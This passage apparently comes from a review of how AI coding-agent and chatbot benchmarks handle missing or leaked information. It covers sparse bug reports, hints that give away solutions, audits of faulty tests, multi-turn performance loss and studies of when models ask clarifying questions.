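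*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that different information matters. The study removed parts of 65 detailed bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Removing both the expected behaviour and the reproduction steps had no significant effect on success. Removing suggested fixes significantly reduced success, multiplying the odds by 0.65, which would lower a 70% success rate to about 60%. Removing clues to the fault's location as well brought the multiplier down to 0.42, which would lower a 70% rate to about 50%.

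The two studies may disagree partly because they used different categories. Kim and colleagues had no separate category for suggested fixes, so they may have counted some fixes as desired behaviour ("it should return an empty list"). The studies also used different models and mostly different tasks. Both found that a few sentences about the result or the repair make a large difference to an agent, while much of the rest of a careful bug report has little effect.

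The 6.4-point fall reflects more than how badly models infer what users want. Kim and colleagues removed the description of the desired behaviour from the request but kept the same hidden tests, which may have rejected some solutions that the shorter request allowed. The chosen tasks also had unusually complete descriptions, so they had more information to remove than a typical benchmark issue. Real users can correct a misunderstanding in a second message, which the study did not allow. Kim and colleagues also did not test the strongest models of the time, which may be better at inferring the missing details.

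### Why estimates of the gap differ

*Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier study by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also rewrote benchmark issues in the style of real requests to coding assistants. Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of each request at once, so its results don't separate the effect of missing information from that of style.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, set out to study how agents cope when something important is missing. They used three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. A language model marked the pieces of information in each task statement and estimated how much each one mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers deleted one or two pieces and had agents attempt the shortened task several times. They then sorted the results:

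- **Benign:** the agents succeeded every time, so they could infer what was missing.
- **Divergent:** the agents sometimes succeeded, and different attempts ended differently.
- **Outcome-critical:** the agents always failed without the missing information.

Deletions that produced a different but valid task were discarded. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

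The losses were much larger than in *RealSWE*. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 47% but recovered to 78% when it could question a simulated user. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 fell from 88% to 69%.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three reference models could solve with full information. This makes it easier to attribute a failure to the missing information, but it also means scores can drop further. The models in *RealSWE* already failed about half the tasks with the original statements, so their scores could drop only on the other half.

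Pu and colleagues also chose the mix of deletions. Half of their MCP-Atlas sample consisted of outcome-critical tasks, which agents had already failed in trials, so a score near 50% is unsurprising. Kim and colleagues instead copied the proportions in real requests. Their figure better indicates how much sparse requests lower scores in practice, while *LHAW* is better for comparing how agents handle a serious omission.

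The number of attempts has the opposite effect. *LHAW* counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while *RealSWE* averages over single attempts. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly half the time would score 50% on single attempts but 87.5% on the best of three. *LHAW*'s scoring therefore understates the harm that missing details would cause a user with one attempt.

A third estimate comes from Deng and colleagues, who removed the requirements and interface from SWE-Bench Pro and left only the problem statement. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to narrow tests that reject valid solutions. People had written the requirements with the tests in view, so without them the models lacked the details that the tests check. GPT-5's 17.5-point fall is therefore not a measure of how badly it handles ambiguity.

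### Evidence from other kinds of work

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with prompts that were on average 42% as long as the originals. They left out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, and struggled in particular to work out the context.

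The experiment used no hidden software tests, so the fall can't have come from a test that expected a particular function name. But the experiment covered only one model, and it changed several kinds of information together, so it doesn't show the separate effect of each.

The same paper shows how hard it is to say how much detail is normal. The expert graders rated 89% of the tasks in the public set as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues list precise specification among the benchmark's limitations, because people at work often have to find out what the task is. Both judgements may be fair, since a written assignment can be realistic even when someone did a lot of work to define the task before writing it.

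*LHAW* also suggests that agents can infer some kinds of missing information better than others. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the tasks that were missing background knowledge, but only 37% of those that were missing a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit. The 92% is a rough figure because the first group was small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent can often work out what jargon means, while only the user may know the spending limit.

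### Statements that give away part of the work

Adding detail also has a drawback, because even an ordinary bug report spares the agent some of the work of finding the fault. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gives agents a faulty web application and no report, so they have to find the fault by using the application. Agents that reliably repair bugs when they have a report passed at most 59.0% of these tasks. They often failed to recognise the fault. In one task, all four agents whose work the researchers examined saw the failure, but only two treated it as a bug. The benchmark gives credit for only one known fault per task, so agents may have repaired others without credit.

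Some bug reports also suggest a fix. Bruno and colleagues found that 19% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified suggest one in words, and 9% suggest one in code. Critics of the benchmark have called these solution leaks. Brand and Denain disagree, because many projects ask bug reporters to suggest a fix, so the suggestions are part of the real task. That is a good defence of the benchmark's realism, but a system that succeeds with a suggested fix has still shown less ability than one that finds the fix alone.

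Requests for new features pose a harder problem, because the hidden tests may call functions that don't exist yet. One SWE-Bench Pro task is to add Google Books as a data source for an online library. The requirements specify the function name "stage_from_google_books". Without that requirement, a system could build a working feature and still fail because it chose another name. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), FEA-Bench supplies the names, inputs and descriptions of new functions. FeatBench avoids the problem by including only tasks that change existing functions, and it gives no hints about how to make the changes.

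*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the least that a designer has to reveal. It separates two decisions: which names to disclose, and how much to say about each. Let C be the code that the original solution added and T the new tests. The paper's rule discloses

(names defined in C and used in T) ∪ (names defined in T and used in C)

where ∪ means that a name in either group counts. If a test calls a new function, the system needs to know its name. If the original solution also contains a helper function that no test calls, the system can name it anything or leave it out.

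For each name on this list, the paper recommends disclosing only its declaration, which states what kind of thing it is, which file it belongs in and, for a function, what inputs it takes. In one task, the system must add a function that chooses a suitable language setting for a computer. The declaration gives the function's name, file and inputs. A fuller hint, 13 times as long, also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to report, which leaves the system little to design.

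On 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the rule disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for the researchers' imitation of the benchmark's own method. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 58.8% of the tasks with no names, 69.5% with the short list and 72.5% with the long one, so the short list provided most of the benefit. Two weaker models gained more from the long list. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, solved 13.0% with the short list and 22.1% with the long one.

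In one experiment, adding descriptions of what each function should do raised scores much further. On 68 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 29.4% with declarations alone and 72.1% when it also had descriptions written by a model that had seen the original solution. A second model, used as a judge, found no solution content in the names and input lists but a good deal in the descriptions. Because the descriptions gave away part of the solution, the higher score doesn't by itself show that they made the test fairer.

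The size of that effect is uncertain. In another experiment on the same 68 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash received similar information in a different layout and solved only 27.9%. Each model attempted each task only once per condition. The descriptions were imitations of SWE-Bench Pro's requirements, so the experiment does not establish how much the original requirements reveal. Deng and colleagues maintain that the originals specify behaviour without leaking solutions.

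The rule also covers only names, so even a perfect list of new functions would not reveal the arbitrary detail in the Django example, which is the value "0-0-0".

### How common the defect is

SWE-Bench Pro still contained arbitrary details despite its added requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. Leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents then investigated each one, using the project's code to tell ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code often resolves, from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. A researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task.

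The first review judged 27.4% of the whole set broken and the engineers judged 34.1% broken, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. It found four main faults:

- tests that insist on details of the solution that the prompt does not mention
- prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce
- tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass
- prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour

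OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it no longer considered informative. After the audit, it withdrew the recommendation.

Systems can pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from them, because solving every other task would give a score of only 70%. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests let through, and others may come from lucky guesses or contamination. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the true score should be higher or lower.

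Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that would reject a reasonable correct solution. (They call such tests "overspecified", which is different from an overspecified task, whose statement gives too much away.) They gave each task statement and its tests to two language models from different companies and asked whether the tests would accept every correct repair by a competent developer who had seen neither the tests nor the original solution. They counted a task as faulty only if both models answered no. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

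Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks as faulty. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that only 5–10% of Verified was flawed, extrapolating from tasks that leading systems failed. Aggarwal and Hu's standard is broader because they count a task as faulty if its tests would reject at least one reasonable solution, even when most systems happen to make the expected choice. Their figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because they had no set of sound Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms.

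On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The gap was still more than 50 percentage points among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain it. The researchers also had a language model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, and when they regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed.

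Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on how many of the failed patches were correct. If that full 61% were correct, the best submissions would gain up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

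### What a designer has to decide and publish

When a test requires a detail that the task statement omits, the designer can add the detail to the statement or loosen the test. Adding the detail makes the result fair but narrows what the task tests. Loosening the test avoids that narrowing but can let wrong answers pass. In one repair, Aggarwal and Hu changed a test that had required a specific file path so that it accepted any absolute path containing the program's name, including paths that the issue gave no reason to expect.

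How much the task statement should say depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark of coding skill under clear instructions can state every requirement that the tests enforce, as long as it does not describe the solution. A benchmark of how systems handle ordinary requests should omit the details that users leave out. The designer then has to check that the system can find each missing detail in the materials or ask for it, and that the tests accept every reasonable choice where the request leaves one open.

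Readers can interpret the score only if the designer publishes the exact text that systems receive, including any hints, and says who wrote it and whether the writers had seen the tests or the solution. Readers also need to know whether the system could ask questions and how many tasks an audit found faulty. If the budget allows, designers can report scores for a full and a sparse version of the same tasks. The difference between the scores measures how well a system handles missing information only if the tests accept every solution that the sparse version allows.

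## Information that arrives over a conversation

In a conversation, the user can add missing details in later messages, and the model can ask for them. Some tests spread a task's information over several messages, and others check whether the model asks for what is missing.

### One instruction in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks from existing single-turn benchmarks and split each instruction into pieces they call shards. One of their examples is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The sharded version contains the same information in five pieces:

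1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always states the goal, and the others can come in any order. If a model answers before the shard about the melting arrives, its answer will probably be three hours, and it will later have to replace that answer.

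GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them. They then compared three conditions:

- **FULL:** the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- **CONCAT:** the model gets all the shards in one message, as a list.
- **SHARDED:** the model gets the shards over several messages, at most one at a time.

In most of the SHARDED conversations, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best and rewords it as a natural reply. If the model being tested asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can reply with the shard about melting. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. A program grades each complete answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. The tested model can therefore make several attempts in a SHARDED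 conversation but only one in the FULL condition, which gives the SHARDED condition an advantage.

The CONCAT condition checks whether splitting an instruction into shards lowers scores by itself. Rewording an instruction might lose a detail or make it harder to follow, which would lower the SHARDED score even if the conversation format had no effect. But CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. CONCAT and SHARDED contain the same shards, so lost information can't explain a much larger fall in SHARDED. The CONCAT average is high partly because the researchers dropped any instruction whose CONCAT score fell below 80% of its FULL score in trial runs, which is a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair.

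The simulated user and the grading program could also have made mistakes. The researchers read 200 of the conversations and found that such mistakes affected the result in only about 2%.

### How far the scores fell

The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions, with ten runs of each instruction in each condition, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. There were six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces. These are the scores for GPT-4o, out of 100:

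| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SHARDED as a share of FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 69% |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 | 45% |
| Tool calls | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 68% |
| School maths | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 | 72% |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 49% |
| Summaries | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 | 44% |

The study's best-known result is an average relative fall of 39%. Laban and colleagues calculated the percentage fall for each model on each task, then averaged those percentages. A drop from 23.9 to 10.6 on summaries therefore counts for more than a drop from 93.8 to 67.9 on maths, although the second is about twice as large in points.

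The paper also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, or 28% in relative terms. Those figures can't be averages over all six tasks, because no model scored above 55 on captions or 32 on summaries even with the full instruction. They are closer to what strong models scored on the four tasks graded as right or wrong. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 94% on those tasks with full instructions and 63% in conversation.

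### Lower ability or less consistency

A lower average can mean that a model has become unable to solve some problems, or that it solves the same problems less consistently. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues computed three numbers from the ten runs of each instruction:

- **Mean performance** is the average score.
- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile of the scores, which shows how well the model does in its best runs.
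- **Unreliability** is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between the best runs and the worst.

Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten FULL runs but in only six of ten SHARDED runs. Its mean falls from 100 to 60 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100 because its best runs still succeed. A second model that always solves six problems out of ten and always fails the other four also has a mean of 60, but its aptitude averages 60 and its unreliability is 0. Trying again would often help a user of the first model but never a user of the second.

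Across the 15 models, aptitude was on average 16% lower in SHARDED than in FULL, and unreliability was 112% higher. For a typical instruction, the best and worst SHARDED runs were about 50 points apart. The more able models were also more consistent in FULL, but all the models were about equally inconsistent in SHARDED.

These percentiles are crude when each run can only score 0 or 100. With two to eight successes out of ten, aptitude and unreliability are both 100, so a model could drop from eight successes to two without changing either figure. A steady aptitude means that the model still succeeds sometimes, but only the mean shows how often.

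### What goes wrong in the conversation

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and proposed four.

The models answer too early. On the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

Models also build on their own wrong answers. Successive attempts grew longer, and on most tasks the last one was 20–300% longer than an answer to the full instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests they still contained leftovers from earlier guesses.

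The third cause is that models underuse information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where each message added new documents, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth message, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third.

Finally, the models write too much. On five of the six tasks, a model did better in the conversations where its replies were shortest. Long replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than those of the other models and did no better in conversation.

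All four explanations rest on correlations. For example, an easy problem might both allow a model to wait and make a good outcome more likely. The evidence on length is somewhat stronger because it comes from comparing runs of the same model on the same instruction.

Three further experiments changed the conversation. In one, the user's last message restated every shard. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong grading, this recap raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored in CONCAT. The recap contains everything in the CONCAT message, so the earlier conversation most likely caused the remaining 14-point gap. Restating all the earlier shards in every message raised the average less, to 65.3.

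Another experiment lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. With full instructions, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 even when both the model and the simulated user had a temperature of zero. Even at that setting, a model can give different replies to the same input, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

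The last experiment split 31 instructions into from two to eight shards each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two shards, and splitting an instruction further made little difference.

Length alone doesn't cause the problem. When the same two models translated a German document that arrived two sentences per message, their scores did not fall. They could keep their earlier translation as new sentences arrived, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

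### Newer models and their own earlier replies

The models in that study are now mostly of historical interest. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test in September 2026 on five models, including two much newer ones. They scored each task from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores over the six tasks.

| Model | Gap between FULL and SHARDED |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
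| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 14 points out of 100, over a quarter less than the 19 that the company's earlier GPT-4o lost. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a single-turn ranking is a poor guide to which model's score will drop least in conversation.

The gaps are comparable only within this study. GPT-4o's gap is 19 points here but works out to 28 in the 2025 table, and the two studies differ in several ways. Li and colleagues graded only the final answer. They ran the models at temperature 0, so their results don't show how much a model varies from run to run at ordinary settings. They also limited every answer to 1,000 tokens, whereas the 2025 study allowed reasoning models 10,000. A tight limit could lower scores more in conversation, where answers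 tend to get longer. Li and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of autumn 2026.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished SHARDED conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If earlier mistakes were the main problem, removing them should have closed much of the gap.

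The gap closed only a little. The average score rose by .027, from .550 to .577, while the average gap for the five models was about .19. This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. The score rose by .223 on tool calls but fell by .133 on Python functions, probably because a half-finished program helps a model that has to complete it, while a wrong tool call is better left out. Among conversations with right-or-wrong grading, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

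Deleting the replies also makes the conversation shorter, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers took 264 conversations and repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was .068, almost the same as the .069 from the short replacements.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Most single replacements made no difference, and the ones that did were not especially close to the end. Some of the improvement is probably due to chance, because the researchers chose conversations that had failed and tried several replacements in each. When they retested 60 of the strongest effects, 17 did not hold up across all three runs.

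A product that deleted all of a model's earlier replies would therefore help with some tasks and hurt performance on others. It would need a way to tell which replies to keep, and this study could identify them only afterwards, by rerunning the conversation.

### When wording does the damage

Many chat products search a collection of documents before answering, so the user's wording affects the search as well as the model's reasoning. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested this with 750 questions that need facts from several documents. They combined ten models with seven search methods, added a condition with no search, and simulated 1.5 million conversations.

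Scores were on average 11.7% lower in conversation than with the full question when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest message. The rest of the pattern resembled the 2025 result. With all the messages in the search, the gap between the best and worst runs grew by 47%, while scores in the best runs fell by only 1.9 points.

The CONCAT condition showed that conversation did not always cause the losses. The figures below are points lost on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely an answer matches the stored one, so a minus sign means a gain.

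| Search method | Lost through rewording (FULL to CONCAT) | Lost through separate messages (CONCAT to SHARDED) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense search, which compares meanings | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which first picks out names | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

With keyword search, rewriting the question in chatty sentences caused the entire loss. Spreading those sentences over several messages recovered part of it, because each message gave the search another chance to find the right document. HippoRAG uses a language model to extract the names before it searches, so rewording barely affected it, and most of its loss came from the conversation. If the study had compared only FULL with SHARDED, both losses would have seemed to come from the conversation, and a developer using keyword search would have tried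 to fix how the system handles multiple messages instead of how it handles chatty wording.

Even in cases where models found every necessary document both with the full question and in conversation, their answers scored 11.6 points lower in conversation. The average loss also differed widely between models. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest in both conditions, lost 5.4.

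### Conversations with nothing missing

In *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), every user message is a complete request. Each conversation has up to eight user messages on related subjects, and the tested model answers the last one. GPT-4.1 then compares that answer with the one the tested model gives when it receives the last message alone. If the earlier messages made no difference, each answer should win about half the time.

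Answers given in conversation won 47.6% of the comparisons for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, winning 53.2%. So an earlier conversation can make answers worse even when the model has all the information it needs.

This finding is milder than a failed task, because a win rate shows how often the judge preferred an answer, not by how much. The judge might also mark down a final answer that is reasonably short because the model covered part of the subject earlier.

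Graf and colleagues then trained a small version of Olmo 3 on 10,000 extra conversations, and its win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. With a different training method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, 20,000 conversations raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2% and left the MMLU score unchanged. Part of the gap therefore comes from a lack of conversations in the training data, and developers can reduce the gap by adding more.

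### Is one fact per message a fair test?

People rarely split a maths problem across five messages, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that dividing instructions as finely as possible is unrealistic and may even be adversarial. But when they split instructions into only two shards, performance fell by about as much as with eight. This is good evidence that extreme splitting did not cause the result, though the experiment covered only 31 instructions and two models from 2024.

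The paper also argues that its simulated conversations are easier than real ones, because the simulated user always states the goal at the start, supplies every detail by the end, and never gets confused or gives up. If so, the loss in real conversations is probably larger than 39%.

That doesn't follow so easily, because the simulated user is unhelpful in other ways. A real user who knows that snowballs melt might object on hearing "three hours", but the simulated user moves on to the next fact. Real users can also paste in a whole document or start again with a better request. Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message, and mention that users of one coding tool already do this.

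A vague first request is more realistic than a gradual release of facts. In the coding sessions that Kim and colleagues collected, most first requests contained little beyond a statement of the problem. The experiments give good reason to expect some loss in performance when a user adds requirements later. They can't show how large that loss is in ordinary use, because it depends on how people write and how they react to a wrong answer.

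### Why a single-turn test can't reward a question

The models in these experiments could have avoided many of their early mistakes by asking for missing information. But a single-turn test discourages questions, just as right-or-wrong grading discourages answering "I don't know". In the web server example, a system that asks whether old versions of the phone app can handle error codes gets no reply and fails, while one that guesses may pass.

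Let p be the chance that a guess succeeds, q the chance of success once the user has answered a question, and c the cost of interrupting the user, on the same scale. In a single-turn test, guessing earns p on average and asking earns 0. In a conversation, asking earns q − c, so it is the better choice whenever

q − c > p

If a guess is right half the time, an answer from the user raises the chance of success to 95%, and interrupting the user carries a penalty of 0.10, then asking has an expected score of 0.85 and guessing has 0.50. A model that always guesses would therefore be a worse assistant than one that asks, even though it would score higher on a single-turn test.

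To measure how well a model asks for information, a conversational test has to grade the model's questions as well as the final result. Otherwise, a lucky guess scores as well as an answer reached through good questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MediQ, a medical test in which models can question a patient. One mid-sized model got 60–70% of the cases right using only the incomplete description it started with.

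### Picking the right question

Grading a question is hard when many questions would be reasonable. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, got round this by using problems in which exactly one fact is missing. A problem consists of some quantities, the rules that connect them, the values already known, and a target to work out. It is underspecified if the rules and known values don't settle the target. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then

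y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The right question is how many eggs she had at first. Asking how many she ate would be useless, because the problem already gives that number. The model picks a question from a list, so a program can grade the choice.

The best models of the time did well on school maths but badly on logic and planning. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91% of the maths word problems, but for only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the block-stacking planning problems. A simple program that searched up to ten steps backwards from the target got 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning.

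To check whether the models simply couldn't do logic, the researchers looked only at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. This raised the share of right questions on planning problems, though the best result was still only 54%, and it made almost no difference on logic problems. A model that is able to solve a problem can therefore still fail to identify what is missing from it.

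*QuestBench* is a multiple-choice test in which the model needs to ask only one question. It doesn't test whether a model would think of the question unprompted or know when to stop asking.

### Knowing when to stop

Huang and colleagues extended the method to problems with several missing facts. They define the degree of underspecification, k, as the smallest number of facts that will settle the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. In their example, a player in a guessing game knows only that the animal can swim, and it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always identifies the animal, and no smaller set of traits does, so k is 3. The player may need only one question, because if the animal has gills, it must be the shark.

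Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, covers mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and a game of 20 Questions. In the tasks with a fixed list of facts, the model asks for one fact at a time and decides after each reply whether to answer or go on. Each problem appears several times with a different hidden answer, so a model can't do well just by naming the likeliest one. The test records two results separately:

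- **Final accuracy:** whether the model's answer was right.
- **Final sufficiency:** whether the facts it had gathered left only one possible answer.

A model that names the dolphin after asking only about gills may be correct, but it has not gathered enough information, because the animal could still be the penguin or the turtle. A model that asks all three questions and then says "turtle" when the animal has feathers has gathered enough information but answered incorrectly.

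The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always detected that something was missing. They judged only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems to be complete. But they underestimated how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. When they had to name the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling them how many were missing helped only a little. They solved the problems when given the facts, so their weakness was in asking for information rather than in logic.

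If a model's first question was bad but its second was good, most models gathered enough information almost as often as if they had started well. When more facts were missing, success depended more on continuing to ask questions. In the medical problems, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually collected every fact. For example, a doctor needs to know whether a pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination.

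These results also show that conversation does not always make models perform worse. On the logic and biology problems, models often gathered more of the information they needed by spreading a fixed number of questions over several messages than by asking them all at once, because each reply could guide the next question. But on some simpler maths problems, having to ask for one fact at a time made them stop early and guess.

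### Asking during a programming task

Real programming tasks have no list of permitted questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. They compared three settings. In Full, the agent got the original issue. In Hidden, it got the short version and could not ask questions. In Interaction, it got the short version and had to question a simulated user who could see the original issue and knew which files needed changing.

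Every model solved more tasks in Interaction than in Hidden, but fewer than in Full. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks when it could ask questions as when it had the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. Pu and colleagues later found, similarly, that Claude Opus 4.5 recovered much of its lost performance when it could question a simulated user.

But the agents in Interaction had to ask questions. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full or the short issue and let it decide whether to ask. One prompt said that it could ask if anything was unclear, while another stressed that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each agent failed to ask about a short issue and how often it asked needlessly about a full one.

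| Model | Mild prompt: failed to ask | Mild prompt: asked needlessly | Strong prompt: failed to ask | Strong prompt: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

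Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at both with the strong prompt. Llama asked nearly every time, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. One sentence in the prompt took Claude Sonnet 3.5 from rarely asking to often asking too much, so a claim that a model "doesn't ask questions" should state what instructions it had. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it could miss questions from an agent that explores the code for longer before finding a gap.

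When the agents had to ask for information, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they got similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user would be unlikely to know.

The shortened issues are vaguer than most naturally vague ones, which tend to include some error messages and code. The simulated user can pass on only the file locations and what the original issue contains, so no question can uncover a detail missing from that issue, such as the "0-0-0" in the Django example.

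Asking at the right moment is also not enough. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise from the internal activity of four small open models when a conversation still lacked information. Each time the detector signalled a gap, the model had to ask a clarifying question, which a simulated user then answered. Information was missing for 74–88% of the detector's signals, compared with 54–58% of signals given at random. Yet the models did not reliably complete more tasks with the detector than without it. Replacing it with one that was always right about when information was missing improved task completion by at most 8 percentage points. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difficulty lies in using the user's reply.

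Huang and colleagues found something similar in larger models. When they gave several models the same questions and replies from a finished game of 20 Questions and asked for the hidden object, some named it far more often than others.

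## Real people and simulated users

In the conversation tests described so far, a language model usually simulated the user. A real person chooses what to tell the model being tested and what to do with its reply. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem but still be little help to a person who has that problem.

### A randomised study of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a description of symptoms and imagined having them at home. They then chose which of five healthcare options they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant.

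Three doctors revised the ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that fitted each case. A participant's answer to the second question counted as correct if it included at least one condition from those lists.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

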